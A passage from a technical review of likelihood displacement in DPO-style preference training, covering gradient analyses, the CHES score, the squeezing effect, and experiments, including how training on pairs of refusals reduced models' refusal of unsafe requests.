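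Suppose the vocabulary consists of No, Never and Yes, No is the preferred response and Never the dispreferred one, and the output vectors are fixed so that only h moves. Training moves h in the direction of the vector for No minus the vector for Never, which is (0.2, 0). The table shows what happens if the first coordinate of h goes from −0.5 to 0.5. The second coordinate adds the same amount to all three scores, so it doesn't affect the probabilities.

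| Token | Output vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No (y+) | (−1, 0.5) | −1.0 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Never (y-) | (−1.2, 0.5) | −1.2 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Yes | (1, 0.5) | +1.0 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

Training has made No more likely than Never, as intended, and the loss has fallen slightly, from 0.693 to 0.683 at β = 0.1. But No has lost almost half its probability, and Yes is now the most likely answer. The vectors for No and Never are nearly the same, so subtracting Never from No removes almost everything that makes No a negative answer. The remaining difference points from an emphatic negative toward a milder one, and moving h further in that direction leads to Yes. Because this difference is so small, h has to move a long way to widen the margin between No and Never. For every 0.2 that No gains on Never in log-probability, Yes gains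 2 on No.

The score of No falls whatever the starting value of h, but to first order its probability falls only if Yes is more than a tenth as probable as Never. If Yes is less probable than that, No gains more probability from the decline of Never than it loses to the rise of Yes.

A pair of opposites behaves differently. If the data prefer Yes to No, h moves along (2, 0), which raises the score of Yes by 2, lowers the score of No by 2, and increases the probability of Yes. However, a variant spelling of Yes with the output vector (1.5, 0.5) would gain 3 in the same step and could take probability from Yes, which would be benign displacement.

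The example leaves out one of the forces in the theorem. If the output vectors could also move, m would include the term (1 − p+ + p−)‖h‖², which is at least 0.26 at the start. The forces in the example add up to only −0.04, so No would gain probability at first. In a real network, the speed at which h moves relative to the output vectors depends on all the layers that produce h, and the theorem doesn't determine which force is larger. Experiments provide evidence that the downward forces can outweigh the upward one. Razin and colleagues saw preferred tokens lose probability even when they trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a single pair.

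### Longer responses and the CHES score

A response of many tokens has many hidden embeddings, one for each prefix (the prompt plus the tokens so far). Razin and colleagues treat each embedding as a free parameter that training can adjust separately, a simplification known as the unconstrained features model. In a real transformer, the same layers compute all the embeddings, so an update that changes one also changes the others. Razin and colleagues also assume very small training steps and, for longer responses, that y+ and y- differ in their first token.

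Under these assumptions, the two responses share only the embedding of the prompt and the output vectors. The prompt's embedding contributes the same terms as in the single-token case. The output vectors contribute new ones, because every position in both responses uses them. The third theorem shows that these new terms lower the log-probability of y+ more when the following quantity is larger:

Σ a(k, j) h+(k)·h−(j) − Σ b(k, j) h+(k)·h+(j)

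Here h+(k) is the embedding from which the model predicts token k of y+, and h−(j) is the embedding from which it predicts token j of y−. Each sum runs over all pairs of positions. The prediction error at a position is the vector with 1 at the actual token and 0 elsewhere, minus the model's predicted probabilities. The coefficients a and b lie between −2 and 2 and measure how similar the prediction errors are at the two positions.

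Razin and colleagues found that the coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets they examined. They set all of them to 1, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

CHES = H+·H− − ‖H+‖²

H+ is the sum of the hidden embeddings for y+, and H− is the sum for y−. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the probability of y+. Computing the score takes one pass over the dataset and no training. In tests on two preference datasets, it correctly ranked groups of pairs by how far the probability of y+ fell.

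The CHES score has the same form as the condition of Yuan and colleagues, under which the probability of y+ falls if g+·g− − ‖g+‖² is positive. They share this form because the gradient with respect to the output vectors consists of hidden embeddings multiplied by prediction errors. Replacing every product of prediction errors with 1 turns the entanglement condition for the output layer into the CHES score. The score can thus serve as a quick estimate of entanglement in the output layer alone.

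The CHES score is an unusual measure of similarity. Two identical responses score 0, far from the maximum, which is appropriate because training on such a pair changes nothing. The score also depends on length. If all the hidden embeddings were the same unit vector, a pair with 10 tokens in y+ and 20 in y- would score 200 − 100 = 100, but exchanging the lengths would give 200 − 400 = −200. Real embeddings behave somewhat like this. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between embeddings of different responses were positive, and pairs with high scores often had a longer y-. When Razin and colleagues used the score to filter data, they removed this effect by replacing the sums H+ and H− with averages over tokens.

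The theory also covers datasets with more than one pair. Another pair can further lower the probability of y+ if it uses the text of y+ as the dispreferred response to another prompt, and sometimes even if its responses are quite different from y+. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a formula for the change in any response's probability, based on how its hidden embeddings align with those of y+ and y-, but they concede that it is hard to say in general what kind of response will gain probability.

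### Text that both responses share

Yuan and colleagues studied a different kind of similarity, in which y+ and y- have the same length and differ by one token in the middle. Their result depends on the assumption that the model assigns a higher probability to the shared text after that token in y+ than in y-.

Suppose the next shared token has probability 0.9 in y+ and 0.7 in y-. A gradient step changes the token's score by the prediction error, which is one minus its probability, so raising y+ adds 0.1 and lowering y- subtracts 0.3. If the contexts are so similar that both changes apply in full, the score falls by 0.2. DPO in effect trains the model both to predict this token and not to predict it, and the second effect is stronger because the model gave the token a lower probability in y-.

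If the shared token has only one alternative, its log-probability in y+ falls by 0.04 per unit of step size. Where the responses differ, the preferred token's log-probability rises by 1 if the two candidates start out equally likely. More than 25 such shared tokens would outweigh this gain and lower the probability of y+ as a whole, even though the model has learned the one distinction in the pair.

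To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to label the sentiment of short statements. The log-probability of y+ rose when the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", but fell when both responses also included the word "sentiment", and fell further when they included "sentiment based on my judgement". The cosine between the two responses' gradients was negative for the single words and positive for the longer responses, and it increased with the amount of shared text. The token-level gradients of the two sentiment words pointed in opposing directions, while those of identical tokens were strongly aligned, in some cases almost perfectly.

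### The squeezing effect

The accounts so far focus on how similar y+ and y- are. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, focus instead on how unlikely y- is. They analyse training that lowers the probability of one token, y-, in a softmax while h stays fixed. A gradient step of unit size lowers the score of y- by 1 − p− and raises every other token's score by that token's probability. A token with probability 0.70 has its score raised by 0.70, and one with probability 0.09 by only 0.09.

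The most likely token other than y- therefore always gains probability. If it dominates the distribution, every other token loses probability, including those that training never pushed down. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. The third column of the table below shows one such step when y- has only 1% of the probability.

| Token | Before | After pushing y- down | After also pushing y+ up |
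| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current favourite | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| y+ | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Another token | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| y- | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The favourite token gains 0.10 in probability. Less than 0.01 of this comes from y-, and the rest comes from y+ and the other token. If all tokens had started with the same probability, the step would have divided what y- lost equally among the remaining tokens. The effect is strongest in models that are already confident, and it grows as y- becomes less likely. Offline training is prone to it because humans or other models often wrote the responses, so the model being trained may assign both a low probability.

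The factor c should weaken the push once the model separates the pair well, but it does so slowly. Mouiche and Bahi measured a margin of 14.45 in Pythia-410M, which at β = 0.1 reduces c only from 0.5 to 0.19. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) makes a similar point about models that process images and text. It attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", dispreferred responses to which the model already assigns low probability and whose gradient DPO often fails to suppress.

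Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 pairs and tracked several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including paraphrases of y+ and y-. During DPO, all the tracked responses lost probability, and paraphrases of y- fell faster than those of y+. To see which tokens gained probability, they recorded the model's most likely next token at each position in y+. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports the same pattern for DPO on programming tasks.

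This measurement shows that the model's predictions became much more concentrated. It is weaker evidence that the tokens that were most likely at first gained probability, because Ren and Sutherland identified the most likely token again at each measurement, and it could have changed between measurements. Each of these tokens is also predicted from the preceding part of y+, so the model would not necessarily write them together as a response.

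### Where the explanations disagree

The last column of the table above raises an objection to squeezing as an explanation of displacement, because DPO pushes y+ up at the same time as it pushes y- down. Pushing y+ up lowers each other token's score by that token's probability, which exactly cancels the increases that cause squeezing. Only the scores of y+ and y- change, as in the refusal example with independent scores, and the favourite's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.52. Razin and colleagues prove that y+ never loses probability in this setting, with single-token responses and a fixed h. Yuan and colleagues prove the same for a model that spreads its probability evenly over a number of tokens.

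Ren and Sutherland accept that the two pushes cancel when they act in the same context, but argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts are dissimilar. After the first token on which y+ and y- differ, the contexts are never identical. The push against y- then raises the most likely continuation in the context of y-, and shared parameters transfer part of that change to y+. The size of this transfer has to be measured, since Ren and Sutherland's proof covers only the downward push. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* equates squeezing with likelihood displacement and attributes it to downward pushes along directions in which the loss curves sharply. The single-token case shows that the two are distinct, since a downward push can squeeze y+ while the complete DPO update raises it.

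All three accounts attribute the fall to the push against y-. They differ most clearly on which responses gain probability. Under squeezing, the responses that gain are those that are already likely, regardless of meaning. In the first example, No is the most likely token apart from Never, at 0.40, so a push against Never with h fixed would raise No. Under the theorems of Razin and colleagues, the tokens that gain are those that lie in the direction from y- to y+, whatever their current probability. With h free to move, the theorems imply a gain for Yes. Gradient entanglement concerns only the two responses in the pair, unless one adds the gradient of a third.

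The accounts also disagree about which pairs are most harmful. Ren and Sutherland point to pairs with an unlikely y-, while Razin and colleagues point to pairs whose responses have similar embeddings. A pair of similar refusals that the model has just produced would be a mild case by the first criterion but could be severe by the second.

Results for single-token responses remain hard to reconcile. The preferred word gained probability in the GPT-2 experiment, but lost it in every run where Razin and colleagues trained on a single pair. Those runs included a preference for Yes over No, so the contrast between opposites and near-synonyms cannot fully explain the difference. The experiments also differed in model, amount of data and starting probabilities, and no one has varied these separately.

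### The forward-KL argument

The forward-KL argument, mentioned earlier as a reason to expect the fall, attributes it to where training starts. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive it from an identity that holds for any trained model:

average of β ln(π / π_ref) over responses from the reference model = −β × KL(π_ref ‖ π)

If fine-tuning has made the reference model's responses follow the same distribution as the preferred responses, the left side is the average implicit reward of y+, so this average must fall.

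Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO runs on Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B. When the model was fine-tuned first, the implicit rewards of both responses declined while the margin between them grew. Without fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend and that of the preferred responses stayed above zero. Ren and Sutherland also found that probabilities fell faster after ten epochs of fine-tuning than after one, but they attribute this to squeezing, because longer fine-tuning makes the model more confident. Both explanations fit the observation, but neither implies that displacement requires fine-tuning, and Razin and colleagues saw it in base models that had not been fine-tuned.

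*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes the forward-KL argument as showing that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of the preferred response. The argument holds only if the preferred responses follow the same distribution as the reference model's output, which Song and colleagues consider unrealistic. In a more natural setup, the reference model generates both responses and annotators choose between them. The preferred responses (y+) and rejected responses (y-) then resemble the model's output only when taken together.

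If there are only two responses, the reference model might give each a probability of 0.5. If training changes these to 0.7 for y+ and 0.3 for y-, the log-ratios are 0.34 and −0.51. Their average is −0.09, which equals minus the forward KL, yet y+ has become more likely. The identity therefore implies that at least one of the reference model's responses becomes less likely, but y- can be the only one that does.

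Even where the premise holds, the argument gives little indication of how far the preferred response's probability will fall. The forward KL measures how far training has moved the model, but the gradient analyses are needed to explain the distance and direction. Rafailov and colleagues describe the outcome as a shift in probability from all the responses in the data towards "extrapolated responses", which may be better or worse.

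### When a fall helps

Song and colleagues give an example in which the shift is an improvement. It has three responses, each with two numerical features: y1 = (1, 0), y2 = (0.5, 0.5) and y3 = (0, 1). The reference model gives each response a probability of one third. The model's score and the true reward are each a weighted sum of the features. The data compare only y1 and y2.

The paper gives the reward weights as (10, 1), which would make y1 the best response and lead training to lower the probability of y3. The result that Song and colleagues describe follows if the weights are swapped to (1, 10). The rewards are then 1 for y1, 5.5 for y2 and 10 for y3, so the best response, y3, is missing from the data. DPO can still learn from the comparisons that the second feature is worth more than the first. At β = 1, the ideal model gives y3 a probability of 0.989, y2 0.011 and y1 about 0.0001.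 Although y2 usually wins the comparisons, it loses nearly all its probability, and the model is much better because it now almost always produces y3. The probability of y2 falls at every value of β because its reward is halfway between the other two.

In a simulation with shared features, the data compared only 50 of 100 responses. The best response, which was not in the data, gained probability, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model produced the same pattern, so a fall in the probability of y+ is not enough to tell a faulty offline method from a working online one.

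As in the example with No, Never and Yes, the model learns a direction from two similar responses, and that direction favors a third response beyond the preferred one. Training the model to prefer y2 to y1 moves its weights along (−0.5, 0.5), the difference between the two responses' features. This lowers the score of y1, leaves the score of y2 unchanged and raises the score of y3, which lies furthest along the same line.

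Song and colleagues assume that reward is linear in the features, so the direction from a bad response to a mediocre one also leads to the best. But a person who prefers No to Never may want a milder refusal without wanting a Yes. In that case, the reward rises from Never to No and then falls toward Yes, which no linear function of the first coordinate can express. Revealing this fall would require a second comparison, between No and Yes, because the comparison between No and Never gives no sign of it.

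## Language-model experiments that track where the probability goes

The gradient analyses differ on which responses gain probability when y+ loses it. The question is hard to settle because a language model has too many possible responses to list. One-token answers avoid this problem because a researcher can read off the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each training step.

### One prompt and one-token answers

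Razin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from Persona, a dataset that asks a model whether it would say a given statement. The prompts concerned the view that the ends justify the means. They first fine-tuned each model for one epoch to answer No, Never, Maybe or Perhaps to statements that express this view, and Yes, Sure or a similar word to the rest. Then, for each pair of tokens, they picked ten prompts at random and ran 100 steps of DPO on each prompt separately, with β at 0.1. They discarded runs in which the loss ever rose, which left five to ten runs for each pair.

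The table's third column gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over the runs. The last column compares step 100 with the start of DPO. The sign ␣ marks a token that begins with a space.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall of the preferred token | Main gains by step 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | ␣Yes +0.60, Yes +0.18, ␣yes +0.13 |
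| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | ␣No +0.44, ␣no +0.40 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Yes +0.71, ␣Yes +0.19 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | No +0.84, no +0.02 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | ␣yes +0.69, yes +0.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Sure +0.86, sure +0.01 |

In Llama-3-8B, the probability of the preferred token Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03 when the dispreferred token was No. This was the largest fall in the table, but it was benign because almost all the probability went to other spellings of yes. In OLMo-1B, the probability of the preferred token No fell from 0.85 to 0.01 when the dispreferred token was Never, and the meaning of the answer changed for a time. By step 5, Yes had gained 0.40 on average, and in all eight runs it was among the three tokens that gained most. Although DPO was training the model to prefer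 one way of rejecting the statement to another, the model became more likely to accept it. By step 25, however, ␣no had gained 0.90 and ␣No 0.09, leaving almost no probability for Yes.

The other pairs give weaker evidence of a change in meaning. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer Sure to Yes, the words Maybe, Perhaps, No and Never each ranked among the top three for probability gained at step 5 in only one of five runs. When Gemma-2B was trained to prefer No to Never, Yeah did so in one run of ten.

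The falls in the table are also measured from a peak to a later low, and in several cases training had produced the peak. Gemma-2B's Yes gained 0.88 in the first five steps, so its average starting probability was at most 0.12, and it finished 0.71 above that starting point. The definition of likelihood displacement compares the model before and after training. By that comparison, Gemma-2B's Yes and No, OLMo-1B's Yes and Llama-3-8B's Sure all gained probability on average. This narrows the conflict with the GPT-2 experiment of Yuan and colleagues, in which the preferred word gained probability.

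Displacement can occur without any of the four factors that earlier work had blamed for it: limited model capacity, interference between training examples, responses of several tokens, and the fine-tuning that precedes DPO. Each may still make it worse. In a run with one prompt and one-token answers, no other examples can interfere and the two responses share no text. A single comparison can hardly exhaust the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues tested the remaining factor by repeating the experiment on base models without the initial fine-tuning. The preferred token's probability still fell at some point, by between 0.10 and 0.99.

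In some of these base models, the probability moved back and forth between responses. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer Sure to Yes, the probability of Sure had risen by 0.88 by step 5. By step 25 nearly all the probability was on spellings of "certain", and by step 100 almost all of it was on Sure again. The theorems of Razin and colleagues describe only the direction of change at a given moment, so they do not predict such reversals. The optimizer, RMSProp, may contribute, since it rescales each gradient by its recent size and can keep taking large steps when the gradient is small. However, Razin and colleagues found similar results at half and at five times the learning rate.

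When IPO replaced DPO and the learning rate was ten times lower, five of the six drops in probability were 0.25 or less. The exception was OLMo-1B, where the probability of "No" again fell to 0.01 while the probability of "Yes" rose temporarily.

Razin and colleagues also checked their explanation against the models' output vectors. They split W+ − W−, the direction in which DPO moves the hidden embedding, into a part along W+ and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer for all six pairs, which fits their account of how tokens with a different meaning can gain probability. But the relative length of this part does not predict how far the probability of y+ falls. For No and Never, the perpendicular part was about 20 times as long as the other in Gemma-2B and only 1.4 times as long in OLMo-1B, yet the probability of No fell four times as far in OLMo-1B.

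*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also reports a run in which the log-probability of preferred responses rose slowly and then declined, while that of dispreferred responses fell throughout. Gradient entanglement could explain this pattern. Training tends to shrink the log-probability gradient of y+ and enlarge that of y-, which makes the probability of y+ more likely to fall. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives a similar explanation based on the squeezing effect, which grows stronger late in DPO because y- has become very unlikely by then.

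### Which pairs in a dataset cause the fall

Razin and colleagues tested whether the CHES score identifies the pairs responsible for likelihood displacement in ordinary preference data, which contain long responses and many prompts. They ranked 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-rated responses to general instructions, by score and took 512 around each of the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They then trained the model separately on each subset for one epoch, or only 16 updates at a batch size of 32.

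The average log-probability of preferred responses fell further in subsets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. In every model tested, ordering the subsets by score exactly matched ordering them by this change. Razin and colleagues found similar results with IPO and with AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human preferences.

Razin and colleagues also ranked the pairs by two simpler measures of similarity. The first was edit distance, the number of changes that turn one response into the other, adjusted for length. Pal and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that pairs with a small edit distance cause displacement. The second was the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. Neither measure identified the harmful pairs. In almost all the subsets they formed with these measures, the preferred responses gained probability, and the few decreases were small. A typical mixture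 of UltraFeedback pairs thus caused no displacement within 16 updates, and the large decreases came from pairs with high CHES scores.

Similarity may not fully explain the score's success, since high-scoring pairs often have a longer y−. Razin and colleagues did not include length difference among the measures they compared, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of similar content from that of a long y−. Length could even be part of the mechanism, because a longer y− contributes more token gradients to g−, and a larger g− makes it easier for the probability of y+ to fall.

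The score also sets every coefficient in the underlying theorem to 1, although as many as 31% of them were negative on average. The main justification for the score is therefore that it predicted the falls. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still links displacement to pairs that are similar under model-dependent measures.

### When a fall accompanies better answers

The subset experiments measured only the preferred responses in the data, so they do not show whether the model's own answers got worse. Rafailov and colleagues compared the two in a 2024 paper on overoptimization. They fine-tuned Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, then trained them on 92,000 preference pairs with DPO, IPO or SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 Turbo judged each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts against the summaries in the dataset.

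For each model, Rafailov and colleagues averaged ln(π / π_ref) over held-out preferred responses, negated the average and took the square root. If the assumption behind the forward-KL argument holds, the result approximates the square root of the forward KL divergence. As this quantity grew, meaning preferred responses lost probability, the win rate first rose and then fell. The curve closely follows the one for reverse KL, which a later section covers.

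Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a fall in the probability of y+ is not necessarily a problem and is even necessary for improvement. The first claim follows from the curve, since the probability of y+ had fallen somewhat in the best models. The second is harder to support, because a lower β or more training moves a model further from its reference in many ways at once, and another of these changes could account for the better summaries. Showing that the fall is necessary would require preventing it while leaving the rest of the training intact.

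The usual training statistics did not show where the win rate would change direction. For DPO and SLiC, the win rate had little or no relation to the loss, or to the share of pairs in which the implicit reward was higher for y+ than for y−. For IPO, the win rate was weakly related to this share, but only because larger models did better on both, and the relation disappeared among models of the same size.

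Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern in larger models. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss based on SLiC. The training data were UltraFeedback and a proprietary set of more than 100,000 examples. They used a separate reward model to score the trained model's answers to 433 prompts and those of competitors such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, then converted the difference in scores into a win probability.

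Win probability was highest at middling likelihoods of the preferred responses. A quadratic curve fitted this relation with about 25% less error than a straight line at both model sizes. A quadratic always fits at least as well as a line, and measurements from the same training run are not independent, but an improvement of this size suggests that the relation is curved. The best models also did not have the largest likelihood gap between the preferred and dispreferred responses. In DPO and IPO runs with a very large gap, win probability declined after about 1,000 steps.

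Longer answers do not appear to explain the result. The correlation between the likelihood of y+ and the length of the model's answers was −0.11 for the smaller model and 0.20 for the larger, and neither differed significantly from zero. Adding a loss term that directly raises the likelihood of y+ had little effect on answer quality unless it changed that likelihood noticeably. When it did, raising it too far could again make the answers worse.

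Shi and colleagues attribute the advantage of an intermediate likelihood for y+ to a trade-off. Models that gave y+ a lower likelihood used more varied wording across prompts, which seemed to help with open-ended requests up to a point, but they answered fewer factual questions correctly on NaturalQuestionsOpen and TriviaQA. The best likelihood therefore depends on the task, which a single win rate over mixed prompts can hide.

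The evidence comes from two models in the same family, and a reward model rather than people scored the answers. Shi and colleagues expect other models to behave the same way because most share the same basic architecture. This is a reasonable guess, but their experiments don't test it.

### Warning signs in the next-token probabilities

If a moderate fall can help and a large one can hurt, a developer needs a way to tell when to stop. Shi and colleagues propose watching the model's ten most likely next tokens. The first of their two signals is the entropy of these tokens, which is high when the probability is spread evenly among them and low when one token has most of it.

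In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy rose and then fell, often peaking at the same time as win probability. Suppose there are only two likely tokens. If the token from y+ starts with a probability of 0.9, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The entropy rises to 1 bit as that token's probability falls to 0.5, then returns to 0.47 bits as the probability falls to 0.1. This suggests that entropy rose in the runs as probability spread to alternatives, and fell once one alternative held most of it.

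In this example, entropy is the same at the start and at the end, so its value alone cannot identify which token dominates. Even the reversal does not show that the new dominant token is worse than the old one. Llama-3-8B, for example, switched from one spelling of "yes" to another.

In the hinge-loss runs, by contrast, entropy kept rising while the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens fell, so the model became more likely to pick an unusual token. Shi and colleagues suggest that this can lead to random text or a sudden switch of language, and they therefore use a fall in this combined probability as their second signal. They attribute the difference between the losses to regularization. Their hinge loss included a term that supports the likelihood of y+, and it averaged log-probabilities over tokens, whereas the other two losses summed them, so the losses differed in more than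 their shape.

### Code, where few outputs are correct

A request for advice has many good answers, so probability that leaves y+ has a fair chance of reaching another good one. This is less likely for a programming problem, where a small mistake can make a whole program fail. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B on CodeContests, a set of competitive-programming problems. They had the model write 1,000 Python programs for each test problem, ran the programs on the example tests in the problem description, and submitted ten to hidden tests.

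| Training method | Validation problems solved | Test problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.3% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 19.7% | 22.4% |

After DPO, the model solved none of the problems. A model that wrote a correct program once in 300 attempts would have a 96% chance of producing at least one in 1,000 attempts, so the zero score suggests that correct programs had become very rare on nearly every problem. Xu and colleagues report that after one epoch the model was writing a lot of meaningless code. Their dialogue experiment with a smaller model had no such collapse. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's answers in 53% of comparisons and the supervised model's in 16%.

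The gap between DPO and PPO on CodeContests reflects differences in the source of the programs and the form of the feedback, as well as in the loss. The DPO pairs consisted of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, which the model had not written. PPO learned from programs that the model wrote during training, and test cases determined their reward. Xu and colleagues report pass rates rather than log-probabilities, so the experiment does not show whether the correct programs in the data lost probability before the model's output collapsed.

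A second benchmark, APPS, removes part of this difference. Xu and colleagues had the base model write five programs for each problem and used test cases to label them for iterative DPO. If none of the five was correct, a solution from the dataset served as y+. With five attempts at each introductory problem, the 34-billion-parameter DPO model solved 34.2%, the supervised model 38.6% and the PPO model 44.4%. On competition problems, the DPO model solved 3.7%, the supervised model 3.9% and the PPO model 9.1%.

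With pairs built mostly from the model's own programs, the decline was much milder than on CodeContests, but DPO still did not outperform supervised training. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. On the hardest problems, where the model could not yet write a correct program, the preferred response still came from outside the model.

PPO's advantage also depended on tuning. Basic PPO, with a batch size of 64, reduced the share of introductory APPS problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. The share reached 44.4% only after Xu and colleagues normalized the learning signal, enlarged the batches and gradually updated the reference model toward the trained one. With a 7-billion-parameter model, even tuned PPO did slightly worse than supervised training, at 29.4% against 30.0%.

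### What the probability of a logged response leaves out

Apart from the one-token experiments, studies of displacement mostly track the probabilities of a few stored responses per prompt. When responses are long, the stored ones make up almost none of the total probability. If training reduced a response's probability from 0.00003 to zero, all other responses together would gain only 0.00003. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that a fall in the combined probability of y+ and y- implies a shift to responses outside the pair. That shift is tiny unless similar responses also lose probability.

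The log-probability of y+ is therefore useful mainly as an indicator of how likely the many similar responses are, and it can mislead in both directions. In Llama-3-8B, the log-probability of Yes fell by 3.5 while the model's answer still meant yes. Likewise, a model that starts its replies with a different phrase can give every stored response a much lower probability without changing the substance of its replies. The log-probability of y+ can also rise while a harmful answer becomes more likely, as in the refusal example.

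Tracking more responses helps to some extent. Kim and colleagues saw reworded variants of y+ gain probability in their one-step experiment, and they suggest that such spillover could contribute to displacement. But researchers can only track responses they think of in advance. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* reports that most tracked responses lost probability much faster under DPO than under supervised fine-tuning at the same learning rate. When all the tracked responses lose probability, untracked responses must gain it.

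*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025), a study of online reinforcement learning, tracks how probability moves among the most likely tokens at each position during training. It criticizes entropy over the whole vocabulary as an indirect signal because it averages away these shifts. Tracking the top tokens shows which ones gain probability, but the most likely token at one position does not determine the complete response.

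Sampling from a model and judging the samples shows directly what it now writes. For general instructions, it is often unclear whether a new response is better or worse than y+, so Razin and colleagues used unsafe requests, where a judge can classify each sampled answer as a refusal or a non-refusal.

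## Safety training that makes models less safe

In 2024, Razin and colleagues found that DPO could undo much of two chat models' existing safety training by shifting probability from refusals to compliant answers.

### DPO on a model's own refusals

Razin and colleagues started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose developers had already trained them to refuse many unsafe requests. They took 435 requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe prompts, and used 85% of them, about 370, for training. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If the labels differed, the refusal became the preferred response. If they matched, a reward model chose the preferred response. The researchers then trained each model with DPO for one epoch, which took about a dozen updates at 32 pairs per batch, with β set to 0.1.

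Razin and colleagues trained the models only to refuse, without trying to preserve helpfulness. Yet the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, and by similar amounts on the held-out requests. The average log-probability of the preferred responses dropped by 59.2 for Gemma and 48.1 for Llama.

For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. One request was for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, and Llama's two answers were nearly identical refusals that ended with the same offer of other help. After DPO trained Llama to prefer one refusal over the other, Llama wrote the email. Similarly, in the one-token experiment, training a model to prefer No over Never raised the probability of Yes.

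Few of the preference pairs can have compared a refusal with a compliant response. About 74% of Llama's responses were refusals before training, and in a mixed pair, one of the two responses is a refusal. If more than 70% of pairs contained two refusals, at most about 9% were mixed, or some 33 pairs. This estimate is rough because Razin and colleagues sampled the training responses at a higher temperature than the ones they used to measure refusal rates. The other pairs compared two refusals or two compliant responses. Choosing the preferred response in these pairs at random instead of with the reward model gave similar results, so the harm did not depend on which refusal was preferred.

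The training was also fairly aggressive. Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and chose the highest one that lowered the loss by the end of training. This rate, 5 × 10^-6, was 50 times the one in their one-token experiments. A lower rate might have done less damage, but a developer who followed only the loss would have had no reason to prefer it.

### What the control runs separate

Razin and colleagues compared this run with three others. The first added an SFT term for y+ to the loss. The second replaced the models' own responses with human-labelled SORRY-Bench responses from a range of other models, with one refusal and one non-refusal in each pair. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores.

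| Training | Change in log-probability of y+, Gemma | Change in log-probability of y+, Llama | Refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled responses | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

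The filtered run shows that displacement can occur without harm. The log-probability of Gemma's preferred responses fell by 45.7, almost as much as in the original run, but the model refused more often instead of less. The probability presumably moved to other refusals, which would make the displacement benign.

Filtering also beat adding an SFT term, even though Razin and colleagues had chosen the term's weight to maximize the refusal rate on the training requests. But the filtered run involved far less training, because 5% of 370 pairs is only about 18, less than one batch. A run on a random 5% of pairs would show how much that mattered, but it is not among the four runs they compare. Less training could explain why refusals did not decline, but it does not explain well why they increased. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, and when more were kept, refusals declined again.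 This is consistent with there being few mixed pairs, which tended to have the lowest scores.

The run on human-labelled responses changed the data and also used a fifth of the original learning rate. A lower rate would normally only shrink a fall in the log-probability of y+, but in Gemma that log-probability rose by 54.6. Neither response in these pairs came from the model in training, so data from other models can teach refusal safely if every pair compares a refusal with a non-refusal.

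To find out which pairs lowered refusal rates, Razin and colleagues also trained both models separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals. Refusal rates fell in each case, as they had on the full dataset. This is less surprising for pairs of two non-refusals, because each marks a non-refusal as the preferred response. But the models also became more compliant after training only on pairs of two refusals, which contain no examples of compliance. This is the strongest evidence that displacement, rather than bad labels, can make a model less safe.

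The problem persisted when IPO replaced DPO. The preferred responses lost even more log-probability, 73.4 for Gemma and 65.9 for Llama, and the same three training changes helped.

### The SafeRLHF experiments

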